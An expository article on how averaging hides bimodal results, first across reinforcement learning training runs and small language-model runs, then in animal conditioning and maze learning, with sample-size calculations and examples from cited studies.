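Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, recorded when agents received their first three rewards in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. They combined several exploration bonuses with one learning algorithm, PPO, and trained each combination five times for 40 million frames. In one task, DoorKey 16×16, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal square, and receives a reward only at the end.

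One bonus, State Count, pays the agent for reaching situations it has seldom seen. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) pays it for outcomes that it predicted badly, and Max Entropy pays it for keeping its choice of actions random. The average times on DoorKey 16×16, in thousands of frames, were:

| Method | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 1,242 | 2,277 | 3,187 |
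| State Count | 496 | 558 | 783 |
| Max Entropy | 595 | 1,067 | 3,301 |
| ICM | 1,089 | 1,288 | 1,684 |

Max Entropy reached its first reward in just over half the time ICM needed, but took almost twice as long as ICM to reach its third. Kayal and colleagues suggest that Max Entropy helps an agent explore but may lack a way to prioritise or remember rewarding states.

If a run learned nothing from its rewards and kept searching at a constant rate, its rewards would come at equal intervals on average. PPO without a bonus is close to this pattern, with intervals of 1.24, 1.03 and 0.91 million frames, so it seems to have learned little from its first two rewards. ICM took 1.09 million frames to find the first reward and only 0.20 million more to find the second. It could not have managed this by memorising a route, because the layout of DoorKey changes from episode to episode.

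Max Entropy's last interval, 2.23 million frames, is far longer than its original search. With only five runs, one or two unlucky ones could explain this. The standard deviation of its third-reward time was 3.1 million frames, nearly as large as the average.

Three rewards may also be too few to show learning in an easy task. The agents updated their policies once every 2,048 frames. In an empty room, ICM reached its first three rewards at about 8,900, 13,400 and 18,300 frames on average, which allowed only about two updates between rewards.

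The same study shows how censored runs can make an average misleading. Kayal and colleagues recorded a time of 40 million frames for any run that never found the reward. One method they used, DIAYN, first trains the agent without the task's reward, rewarding it instead for developing behaviours that are easy to tell apart. On a smaller DoorKey grid, with images as input, the average time to first reward in this phase was 32,003,513 frames, with a standard deviation of 17,880,687. These figures fit one run that reached the goal at frame 17,565 and four that never did, so no run took close to the average time.

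The phase lasted only 25 million frames, so the entry of 40 million also includes 15 million frames of searching that each of the four failed runs never did. "One run in five by 25 million frames" would have described the result correctly. On the larger grid, where all five runs failed in this phase, the table gives 40,000,000 ± 0, which looks like an extremely precise measurement even though no run found the reward.

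## Inspecting every training run before averaging

In the DoorKey experiment, the average discovery time was 32 million frames, which matched none of the five runs. Average scores mislead in the same way when some runs succeed and others fail, because the mean falls between the two groups, where there may be no runs.

*A Learning Gap Between Neuroscience and Reinforcement Learning* (Wauthier, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) turns a maze from neuroscience into a small video game. The reward is in the left or right branch, and the agent can find out which by looking through windows before it chooses. The way back closes once the agent enters a branch, so an agent that enters without looking gets the reward half the time.

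The researchers trained PPO ten times and tracked how often each run had reached the reward in its last 100 episodes. Individual runs typically either stayed at 0% or jumped to around 50%, and the mean over the ten runs was 10%. Two runs at 50% and eight at 0% produce that mean, so PPO had failed in eight of its ten runs. The mean would be the same if every run had succeeded in one of every ten episodes.

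The two successful runs, at 50%, had learned to walk to a branch but were still guessing which one to enter. They had discovered the reward but hadn't learned to look through the windows first, which is part of the task. Exploration bonuses raised PPO's average by 20 to 30%. If those are percentage points, four to six more runs reaching 50% by guessing would account for the whole gain, even if no run got better at choosing a branch.

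The lower cluster need not be at zero. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses a point at every step. The mean final return was about −425, but most runs scored around −450 and some scored around −250. If every run had scored exactly −450 or −250, that mean would put one in eight in the better cluster. The mean is a reasonable estimate for most runs here, but a reader who sees only the mean would not learn that the algorithm sometimes needs little more than half as many steps.

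In a task like this, a failed run's score can depend on an arbitrary limit on episode length. A car that never gets out scores −200 if episodes stop after 200 steps and −10,000 if they stop after 10,000. When Patterson and colleagues ran another algorithm with different limits, shorter limits made its average look better and its runs look more alike.

### What different summaries show when two runs in ten succeed

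Suppose two of ten runs reach the full score of 1 and the other eight score 0. The mean is 0.2 and the median is 0. The *interquartile mean* discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With ten runs, common software rounds the quarter down to two scores, so it discards both successes and the interquartile mean is also 0.

| Successful runs out of 10 | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
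|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going from four successes to six moves the median from 0 to 1. The interquartile mean is the same for two successes as for none, and the same for eight as for ten. Only the mean changes with every additional success, and it equals the success rate only because each run scores either 0 or 1.

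Adding an error band to the mean doesn't solve the problem. If a share p of the runs score 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is smaller than p when more than half the runs succeed, and smaller than 1 − p when fewer than half do, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean always leaves out the smaller cluster. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) reports an example from 100 PPO runs on the pendulum-swingup task. About 30% of the runs failed, with scores near zero, and the band didn't reach them. A standard-error band is even narrower. With two successes in ten runs, it extends from 0.07 to 0.33 and contains none of the runs.

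A *performance profile* keeps more of the information. It shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that scored higher. In the example, it stays level at 0.2 from a score of 0 almost to 1, then drops to zero. The level stretch spans the gap between the clusters, and its height is the success rate. A profile of final scores doesn't show when each run improved.

A plot of all ten learning curves also shows this, with eight lines along the bottom and two that rise. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend drawing every run faintly and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. The highlighted curves are then real runs, unlike the mean curve on pendulum-swingup, which followed a path that no run had taken. The faint lines still matter, because with two successes in ten the median run is a failure. Tanaka and Mahmood found the plots readable even with 100 runs.

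If there is only room for a table, the number of successful runs can go next to each result. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) does this for tasks that require memory, so readers can see that one figure is based on ten successful runs out of ten and another on a single successful run. The entry is "never" where no run succeeded.

The interquartile mean looks poor in these comparisons partly because they involve only one task. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended it for benchmarks with many tasks, where researchers can run each task only a few times. A few games with enormous scores can dominate the mean, while the median can stay the same even if nearly half the games drop to zero. The interquartile mean pools the normalised scores of all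 runs on all tasks and averages the middle half. It resists outliers better than the mean and uses more of the data than the median, so it gives a steadier estimate from few runs. The paper also recommended performance profiles, which can show separate clusters of scores.

Patterson and colleagues accept the case for the interquartile mean on collections such as Atari, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible. They object to using it on single tasks, where the runs it discards may be the most important finding. In a task called Cliff World, a small number of their DQN agents learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode. An interquartile mean would leave those agents out of the assessment of DQN.

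The choice of summary can also change which algorithm an engineer uses. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) compared four step sizes for DQN on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task. The step size sets how much each update changes the network. The best single runs came from a step size of 2⁻¹⁰, the best average from 2⁻⁹, and the best protection against very bad runs from 2⁻⁷.

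### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two algorithms are identical and each run has a 60% chance of success. If an experimenter trains each algorithm five times, there is a 33% probability that their numbers of successes will differ by two or more by chance, which is a gap of at least 40 percentage points. The probability of a difference of three or more is 10%.

This happens with ordinary scores too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings on a simulated running robot, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

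An interval around the success rate makes the uncertainty visible. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small numbers of runs. If p̂ is the observed share of successes in n runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For an observed success rate of 60%, this gives:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
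| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |

PPO succeeded on the maze in two of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 6% to 51%. Even five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

Comparing two algorithms takes more runs than describing one. With five runs each, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, finds a significant difference only if the algorithms differ by at least four successes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each algorithm needs roughly

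n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Telling a success rate of 60% from one of 90% takes about 30 runs per algorithm. Telling 60% from 80% takes about 80, and telling 60% from 70% about 350.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give similar guidelines for average scores and warn that the calculated error rates can be wrong when the data violate the test's assumptions. By the same kind of calculation, if scores have a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs per algorithm, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 98. If each run scores either 0 or 100 and 60% succeed, the standard deviation is 49 points, and detecting a 5-point gain in the average takes about 1,500 runs per algorithm.

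A small sample of runs may also include none of an algorithm's rare failures. In a 2023 study, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs scored very badly on Puddle World, where an agent has to cross an area with puddles. At that rate, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures, which would make the algorithm look better and more reliable than it is. The researchers considered about 30 runs enough to estimate the average on this task, but 30 runs still have a 21% chance of including no failures. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

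In their 2024 benchmark study, Patterson and colleagues tested how often too few runs lead to a wrong conclusion. They ran four algorithms 250 times on each of six small tasks, at every setting they considered. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from these results, choosing the best settings in each sample, and ranking the algorithms. With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong in 7% of papers on Cartpole and 54% on Cliff World. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 22% of papers on Acrobot. With 100 runs, it was wrong in at most 1% of papers on every task.

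Some of these errors came from choosing settings using too few runs, so they overstate the risk for someone comparing algorithms whose settings are already fixed. On Cartpole, three runs were usually enough to rank the algorithms correctly even though DQN's results there are strongly bimodal, presumably because the algorithms differed so much. The number of runs an experimenter needs therefore depends on the size of the difference between algorithms as well as on the spread of their results.

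### Missed rewards and unstable learning

On a task with a sparse reward, the lower cluster does not necessarily consist of censored runs, which never found the reward, because two clusters can form without any search. In Cartpole, the agent earns a point for every step on which it keeps the pole up, so every run receives rewards from the start. Yet when DQN was trained on Cartpole 250 times, the average return was near 20, no better than random play, in about 70% of runs and near 250 in the other 30%. The mean across all runs was about 90, which could be mistaken for the return of an agent that has half-learned to balance.

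Patterson and colleagues left out tasks that are hard to explore, because all their algorithms explored only by epsilon-greedy. The failures therefore suggest unstable learning. The results in Puddle World support this reading. DQN's runs there formed one cluster near −600 and another near −200. Smaller step sizes moved runs from the worse cluster to the better one without improving the better cluster's score. On a plot of the mean, that would look like a general increase in skill.

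In the maze, the evidence suggests that PPO's problem was failing to find the reward. PPO improved drastically when Wauthier and colleagues changed how they set the network's initial weights. They attributed the improvement to more varied behaviour at the start of training. Such variety makes a network more likely to find the reward by chance.

The log of first rewards described earlier gives a more direct test. If a failed run's log is empty, the agent never found the reward. If the log contains hundreds of rewards, the agent found the reward but either didn't learn from it or lost what it had learned. The run's learning curve can distinguish these two cases, but its average return over all of training, which the Cartpole figures record, cannot. A log with only one or two rewards is harder to interpret, as with A2C in DeepSea.

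Rewards in the log don't guarantee that the agent learned something general, either. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) describes runs whose results on equations not seen in training fell into two clusters. The stalled runs routinely solved some of their training equations, but on new ones they repeated the same few steps in a loop. Tests found no evidence that parts of the stalled networks had stopped responding, that the mix of training equations was to blame, or that the networks had lost the ability to tell equations apart. With the most effective training schedule, six of eight runs avoided stalling. The paper reports averages both for all runs and for only those that avoided stalling. The latter average was 0.83 under that schedule.

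When a run's log is empty, the learning rule may be at fault rather than the exploration method. In DeepSea, Disco and DQN had learned to avoid the direction of the reward. In Cliff World, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal. More random actions might help such an agent, but so might a learning rule that makes it less likely to get stuck in bad behavior.

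### Separating the chance of success from the skill of successful runs

If a share q of the runs succeed with an average score of s, and the rest have an average score of b, the overall mean is

m = qs + (1 − q)b

When failed runs score zero, an algorithm that succeeds in four runs out of ten and averages 0.9 in those runs has the same overall mean, 0.36, as one that succeeds in nine out of ten and averages 0.4. Someone who can train many copies and keep the best would choose the first algorithm, while someone who can train only one would probably prefer the second.

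In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used this separation to study why language models sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly once they are large enough. They trained small networks of the type used in language models to add numbers, with 200 runs at each size, and tested them on sums longer than any in training. The training examples included the correct answers, so there was no reward to search for, but the results still fell into two clusters.

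Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the long sums exactly right. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where highly successful runs first appeared. A researcher who trained one network of each size would probably see the most common result each time, and might report a sudden leap at a size well above the smallest one that could succeed.

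On a counting task with 250 runs at each size, the mean accuracy of all runs fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The mean accuracy of the successful runs, defined here as those above 50%, improved throughout. The overall mean fell because fewer runs succeeded.

The researchers also tested a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero on a multiple-choice test. With 10% questions, some runs still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20% questions, every run scored around the guessing level or better. The runs near zero did not give answers in the required format.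 Like the successful PPO runs in the maze, those at 25% had learned how to respond but not how to choose. Because most of the network was the same in every run, this experiment may not show how much fully independent training runs would vary.

Scoring answers as simply right or wrong can create an artificial gap between runs, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, based on the probabilities that the models gave to the correct answers, and still found clusters. An intermediate average does not always come from a mix of high and low scores, however. The researchers also trained networks to turn statements into questions, then tested whether they had learned the correct grammatical rule. Most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, but three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so their average fairly described a typical run.

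The split between successful and failed runs depends on the experimenter's cutoff, and real results do not always have an obvious gap between the two groups. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) plots the final returns of 50 runs for each method. On a simulated gene-therapy task, one method's runs formed a dense cluster of low returns and a broad spread of higher ones. At the end of training, 16 of the 50 runs completed the required sequence at most 15% of the time, but the better runs varied too much for a single average to describe them.

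Even with a clear line between successful and failed runs, the average score of the successful runs can fall when an algorithm improves. Suppose four runs in ten succeed with a score of 0.9 and the rest score zero. A change to the algorithm lifts four of the failed runs to 0.5, enough to count as successes, and leaves the others unchanged. The average among successful runs drops from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the overall mean rises from 0.36 to 0.56.

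## Reading the acquisition curves of individual animals

In most conditioning experiments, nearly every animal eventually learns the task, but the animals start learning at different times, which makes the group average rise gradually. Moore and Kuchibhotla trace warnings about this to the 1930s, when the psychologist Krechevsky wrote that valid information about behaviour comes "only by studying the actual individual as an individual".

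In 1956 William Estes described mathematically how averaging can distort learning curves. The average of straight lines is a straight line, but the average of exponential curves with different speeds is not an exponential. Suppose one rat approaches full performance with a time constant of 10 trials and another with a time constant of 100. Their average is 36% of full performance after 10 trials and 82% after 100, whereas a single exponential that reached 36% after 10 trials would reach 99% after 100. Someone who took the average for a typical rat might conclude that rats learn in a fast phase followed by a slow one, although neither rat did. Estes still wanted to use averages, because a theory of how individuals learn also predicts their average curve, so group data can refute it.

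### Measuring onset and abruptness

In *The Learning Curve*, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) reexamined the records of individual animals from several standard procedures. Pigeons pecked a lit key that signalled food, and rats put their heads into a food hopper. Rabbits and rats learned to blink at a signal, rats learned to navigate a plus-shaped maze, and mice learned to find a platform in a pool of water.

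Apart from the two mazes, these are *Pavlovian* procedures, in which the outcome follows the signal whatever the animal does. The pigeon still has to discover that the light predicts food, but it gets the food on the first trial, so a late start to its pecking does not mean it took a long time to find the reward.

Gallistel and colleagues proposed fitting a flexible curve, the *Weibull function*, to each animal's record. On trial t, the expected response is

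R = A(1 − e^(−(t/τ)^s))

where A is the final level of responding, τ sets the time scale and s sets the shape. With s equal to 1, this is an ordinary exponential that rises fastest at the start. As s increases, the curve stays flat for longer and then climbs more steeply, until it is practically a step. The trial at which the fitted curve reaches 10% of its final level gives the onset of responding, and the number of further trials it needs to reach 90% shows how abrupt the rise was.

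In the individual records, responding typically rose abruptly, often almost in a single step. Gallistel and colleagues concluded that the gradual learning curve resulted from averaging. They suggested that an animal gathers evidence about when or how often the outcome occurs and starts responding at full strength once the evidence passes a threshold.

Papachristos and Gallistel (2006) found a similar pattern in *Autoshaped head poking in the mouse*. In most of their mice, poking in anticipation of food increased abruptly, often from one session to the next. The mice differed greatly in how long they took to begin poking vigorously. Even after long training, their poking still showed large, lasting increases and decreases.

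Jumps between sessions are harder to interpret than jumps within one. Animals on restricted food or water lose interest once they are sated, and Moore and Kuchibhotla point out that they may also be too eager at the start of a session. An animal is therefore full during the last trials of one day and hungry during the first trials of the next. Appetite could explain a brief burst of poking at the start of a session more easily than a lasting increase.

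### Gradual rises in individual rats

Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested the claim that responding appears abruptly, using 23 rats. Over 18 days, each rat received 360 presentations of a light or sound that lasted 30 seconds and ended with a food pellet. A light beam across the food tray recorded each time the rat put its head in. Harris subtracted the number of head entries in the 30 seconds before each signal from the number during the signal, and left out one rat that had almost stopped responding after ten days.

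An exponential curve fitted the group average almost perfectly, but it could have done so whether individual rats learned gradually or in steps. The individual records were more consistent with gradual learning. Responding began on trial 24 on average, though one rat did not start until trial 113. Responding then took another 129 trials on average, or more than six days, to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level. Gallistel and colleagues had reported much shorter rises.

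The rise took 129 trials partly because of how Harris measured responding. The rats visited the tray less often between signals as training went on, and subtracting this falling baseline stretched out the rise. With a fixed baseline from the first day, the average onset moved to trial 36 and the rise shortened to 97 trials. The average rise was still gradual, but individual rises ranged from 4 to 355 trials, so a few rats may have changed almost all at once.

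Harris also cites Kehoe and colleagues, who found in 2008 that individual rabbits' inner-eyelid responses grew continuously during conditioning. Since Gallistel and colleagues' survey included rabbits too, a difference between species can't fully explain the disagreement.

### How gradual learning can produce sudden behaviour

Many theories of conditioning assume that an animal builds up an *associative strength*, V, between the signal and the outcome. On each trial, V grows by a fixed fraction k of the distance to its maximum, so that

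ΔV = k(V_max − V)

This produces an exponential curve with no delay. To explain late onsets, Harris added an assumption that psychologists had used since at least the 1940s, namely that the animal does not respond until V exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is a share h of the maximum strength, responding begins after

t₀ = −ln(1 − h)/k

trials. From then on, the visible response is proportional to 1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)). This is another exponential with the same k, and it takes about 2.2/k trials to rise from 10% to 90%.

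Two of Harris's rats show how much learning such a threshold could hide. The last two rows of the table follow from the onsets and rises in the rows above.

| | Rat 21 | Rat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial at 10% of final responding | 13 | 113 |
| Trial at 90% of final responding | 88 | 222 |
| Length of the rise, in trials | 75 | 109 |
| Weibull shape s | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Share of learning hidden below the threshold | 24% | 89% |

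Rat 2's curve looks more like a step than Rat 21's because of its long flat start, although its rise took more trials. In the threshold model, Rat 2 had acquired almost nine-tenths of its associative strength before it showed any sign of learning. Dating the start of its learning from its first anticipatory responses would therefore be about a hundred trials too late.

The threshold model can explain a long delay followed by a fast rise only if the threshold is very close to the maximum strength. If the delay were three times as long as the rise, the threshold would have to be about 99.9% of the maximum. If it were ten times as long, the threshold would have to be within a billionth of the maximum. Late and truly step-like onsets are therefore evidence against this model, but they are not evidence that the animal gains knowledge suddenly, because in Gallistel and colleagues' account evidence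 also builds up before behavior changes, and only the decision to respond is sudden.

Harris compared the threshold model with the Weibull function, which also has three adjustable parameters but can approximate a step much more easily. If rats changed abruptly after a delay, the Weibull function should have fitted better. On average, it explained 30.3% of the trial-to-trial variation in a rat's responses, and the threshold model explained 30.0%. Most of the rest was random variation that no smooth curve could capture. When Harris averaged the responses in blocks of five trials, the percentages rose to 54.9% and 54.3%.

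These results show that gradual learning with a threshold is sufficient to explain the rats' behaviour. But a Weibull function can also describe gradual learning, so the near-tie does not establish that a threshold exists. In a second experiment, Harris trained rats with two signals at once, one always followed by food and the other followed by food only a third of the time. This was a stricter test, because a threshold that belongs to the animal's response system should be the same for both signals. Harris concluded that the results again supported gradual learning.

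What the experimenter records can also make a change look sudden. In Moore and Kuchibhotla's task, only the first of two tones signals water. If the experimenter records only whether the mouse licked, it appears to learn about the second tone late. But the mouse began taking longer to lick much earlier, while it was still making the same mistakes.

### The ratio of intervals that predicts onset

If the time of onset measures learning, some feature of the task should predict it. Balsam, Drew and Gallistel argue in *Time and Associative Learning* that animals learn the times between events, and that this determines how soon conditioned behaviour emerges. Let T be the average time from the start of the signal to the food, and C the average time from one food delivery to the next. The larger the ratio C/T, the more informative the signal is about when food will come. In pigeons, the number of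 trials before pecking began was inversely proportional to this ratio over most of its range, so doubling the ratio halved the number of trials.

Evidence from rats and mice had been inconsistent. In *Information, certainty, and learning*, Harris and Gallistel then tested 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300. The signal was a small light inside the food tray, so rats made the same movement whether they were approaching the light or looking for food. They dated the onset from the trial after which a rat's average poking rate during the signal stayed above its average rate over the whole session.

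The ratio C/T predicted the onset better than C or T alone, and neither C nor T had a detectable effect of its own. The ratio's correlation with the number of trials (both on logarithmic scales) was between −0.84 and −0.92, depending on how strict the criterion was. The relationship was shallower than in pigeons, mainly because the four groups with the highest ratios learned more slowly than expected.

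*Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, from PsyPost, describes an experiment in which some mice received a tone and a reward every 60 seconds and others every 600 seconds. The second group needed about a tenth as many trials, so both groups learned in about the same total time. The mice with widely spaced rewards would appear to learn about ten times as fast on a plot against trials, but the two groups would start responding at about the same point on a plot against time in the experiment.

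After long training, however, Harris and Gallistel's rats poked at a rate roughly proportional to 1/T, the rate of reward during the signal. Two groups with the same C/T could therefore start responding on about the same trial but end up at very different levels. If an experimenter defined learning as reaching a fixed rate, such as ten pokes a minute, rats with a long T would seem to learn later only because they poked less. This may be one reason the earlier results were inconsistent.

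Individual onsets remain uncertain even with a careful definition. One rat's average rate during the signal rose above its overall rate on trial 52 and stayed there. The evidence for a difference reached odds of 4 to 1 on trial 63 and conventional statistical significance on trial 81. When the calculation included the trials before 52, the difference did not reach significance until trial 93.

By the least strict criterion, the onset came after a single trial for 33 of the 144 rats in the 12 groups with the higher ratios. The evidence was statistically significant for only 30% of those rats. A rat that happened to poke a little more during the first few signals, and learned before its average fell back, would also have counted as a one-trial learner.

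### Feeder training and shaping

The rats in the groups with the highest ratios may have learned slowly because they did not notice the food. These rats had no *feeder training* (also called magazine training), in which an animal learns where and when food arrives, whereas the rats in Harris's 2011 experiment had received 20 pellets without any signal the day before. In a separate experiment with 32 rats, Harris and Gallistel found that rats without this training took a median of 39 seconds to reach the first pellet. After five trials, they took 2 seconds to reach a pellet.

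A 39-second delay in finding the food can make the signal much less informative. In the group with a ratio of 300, the food came 14 seconds after the light on average, so a rat that found it 39 seconds after it arrived experienced a ratio of only about 80. In the group with a ratio of 1.5, the same delay would lower the ratio only to 1.26. Even when food arrives regardless of what the animal does, the animal still has to find it, and the short time this takes can distort the measured speed of learning.

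Most laboratories remove this search before recording the curve they publish. For instance, the mice in *Dopamine D2 Receptors in Dopaminergic Neurons Modulate Performance* first spent a session collecting pellets, each delivered 20 seconds after they took the last one. They then moved on to *shaping*, in which the experimenter rewards an easy version of the required action and gradually makes it harder. At first, any poke into a lit hole brought a pellet. Later, the mice had to keep their noses in the hole for up to 400 milliseconds. A mouse could leave this stage once it earned 40 pellets in one session.

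Other laboratories put the reward where the animal has to act. In *A Longitudinal Operant Assessment of Cognitive and Behavioural Changes*, the researchers painted the light in the correct hole with strawberry milk until the mice learned to poke there. *Fully autonomous mouse behavioral and optogenetic experiments in home-cage* describes a water spout that starts within easy reach of a mouse in its cage and moves 3 millimetres away after every 20 rewarded licks. The mouse follows the spout into an opening where a device can later hold its head still. If the mouse does not lick for 12 hours, the spout moves closer again.

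These procedures remove different parts of the discovery problem. Feeder training shows the animal where the reward is, and shaping leads it to the action that earns the reward. When the main task begins, the animal may only have to learn which signal matters. A curve that starts there fairly measures how the animal learns about signals, but it is misleading to compare it with the curve of a program that began with random actions and no help.

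Shaping also gives the animals unequal amounts of experience. In *Expression of constitutively active erythropoietin receptor in pyramidal neurons*, mice had to make at least 35 pokes on each of three consecutive days before they moved on to telling lit holes from unlit ones. A mouse that was slow to discover poking would spend longer in the first stage, but its curve for the second stage would still start at day one. If a drug or mutation slowed only the first stage, the second curve might show no effect. Experimenters can reveal such an effect by reporting how long each animal spent in each stage and how many never completed it.

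### Timing discovery and improvement in the same animal

The labyrinth experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues used no shaping. The mice explored the maze freely, making about 2,000 choices of direction an hour, and a sensor could record when each mouse first drank, so no fitted curve was needed to date that event. Many of the mice later improved suddenly, from one minute to the next. One mouse's reward rate, for example, jumped fivefold long after its first drink, while it was mastering the skill.

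*Distinct Age-Specific Effects on Olfactory Associative Learning in C57BL/6 Substrains* divides each successful mouse's learning curve into a shallow "exploring" phase and a steep "learned" phase. The mice earned a little over two water rewards a day in the exploring phase, so they had already discovered the reward. They earned 32 or more a day in the learned phase, and readers could also mistake this late improvement for discovery.

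The contrast arises partly because the researchers defined the phases by the slope of the curve. The plateau is also a poor measure of skill. Each reward was 15 microlitres of water, so 32 rewards come to 480 microlitres, while a mouse's stomach holds about 400. Once a mouse can fill its stomach in a session, further improvement in its choices hardly affects the number of rewards. Its reaction times or share of correct choices would be better measures.

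### Aligning curves at a criterion

When no sensor records the moment of discovery, the experimenter can choose a criterion, such as a certain share of correct choices, and line up the animals' curves at the point where each one meets it. Moore and Kuchibhotla recommend this for recordings of brain activity, because the experimenter chooses when training starts, which has little to do with when an animal learns. Plotting the curves backwards from that point shows whether the animals had been improving for a long time or had stayed at chance until shortly before they met the criterion.

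However, the criterion itself can create the sudden change. Suppose an animal guesses between two options throughout an experiment, and the experimenter aligns its record at the first run of five correct choices. Guessing takes 62 trials on average to produce such a run. The trial just before the run must be an error, or the run would have started earlier. So the aligned graph jumps from 0% to 100%, stays there for five trials and then falls back to 50%, although the animal has learned nothing.

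Harris found the same problem in a more sophisticated method, a program that Gallistel and colleagues had written to find *change points*. These are the trials at which the slope of an animal's cumulative response count changes most clearly. When Harris aligned the records of 22 rats at their main change points, average responding jumped from one trial to the next, as it had in an earlier experiment by Morris and Bouton.

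Harris then simulated 22 rats whose underlying response strength grew gradually, adding random variation as large as that in the real records, with a standard deviation of half the final response level. The program found change points in the simulated records too, and the aligned average showed almost the same jump. With that much variation, the response rises by chance by more than its final level in about one of every 13 pairs of neighbouring trials. The program tends to place change points at these pairs, and aligning the records at those points makes the chance rises coincide in the average.

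Real steps would look the same on this plot, so the simulation does not show that the rats learned gradually. Experimenters can still use it as a check by running simulated gradual learners through the same analysis and seeing whether the real jump is larger. They can also choose the alignment point using only the odd-numbered trials and plot only the even-numbered ones. If chance variation is independent from trial to trial, variation on the odd trials then cannot produce a jump on the even ones.

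Some criteria for learning depend on how the animal performs much later. A learning-curve program from MIT defines the learning trial as the first one at which there is 95% certainty that the animal performs better than chance for the rest of the experiment. This helps avoid mistaking a lucky run for learning. However, if an animal learns early and loses interest near the end, the program may place its learning trial far too late or find none.

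The aligned average leaves out animals that never meet the criterion, just as it left out runs without a reward in the ten-run example. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, a study across several laboratories, plots every mouse's curve and the cumulative share of mice that had become proficient, so readers can see this omission. The individual curves stop at day 40, when the training procedure suggests dropping mice that have not learned.

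One can also analyse individual records without deciding beforehand whether learning is sudden or gradual. *Exploring learning trajectories with infinite hidden Markov models* describes each mouse's behaviour as a set of states, each with its own rule linking what the mouse sees to what it chooses. The model adds a new state when behaviour changes abruptly and lets the rule within a state drift from session to session. The researchers fitted it to more than 100 mice, each followed over thousands of trials, so a single mouse's record could contain both kinds of change.

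## Testing what an animal knows apart from how it performs

In Harris's threshold model, a rat can finish almost nine-tenths of its learning before its behaviour changes, but Harris had to infer this hidden learning from the shape of a curve. Experimenters can look for it more directly by adding or removing a reward. If an animal's performance then changes faster than the animal could have learned, it must have known more than it had been showing.

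### Learning a maze before it contains food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. Some rats found food at the end from the first day. Others found none until day 3 or day 7, and Blodgett fed them elsewhere later in the day. Until the food appeared, these rats kept entering blind alleys almost as often as at the start. Within a day or two of finding it, they made nearly as few errors as the rats that had been fed there from the first day.

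Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a 14-junction maze and 17 days of runs. One group found food every day, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows a steady fall in errors for the rats that always found food and a slight fall for those that never did. The third group performed like the group that never found food for ten days, then improved sharply on day 12. That was the first run on which the food could have affected their choices, since on day 11 they reached it only after their last turn. Ormrod (2008) notes that they later surpassed the rats that had found food every day.

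This is *latent learning*, which does not show in an animal's behavior until the animal has a reason to use it. When there is no food to reach, a rat loses little by looking into a blind alley, so the error count depended on what the rats wanted as well as what they knew.

It is less certain whether the rats learned without any reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviews 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticises the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The experimenter took each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which may well have been a reward even without food. This would fit the slight improvement of the unfed rats.

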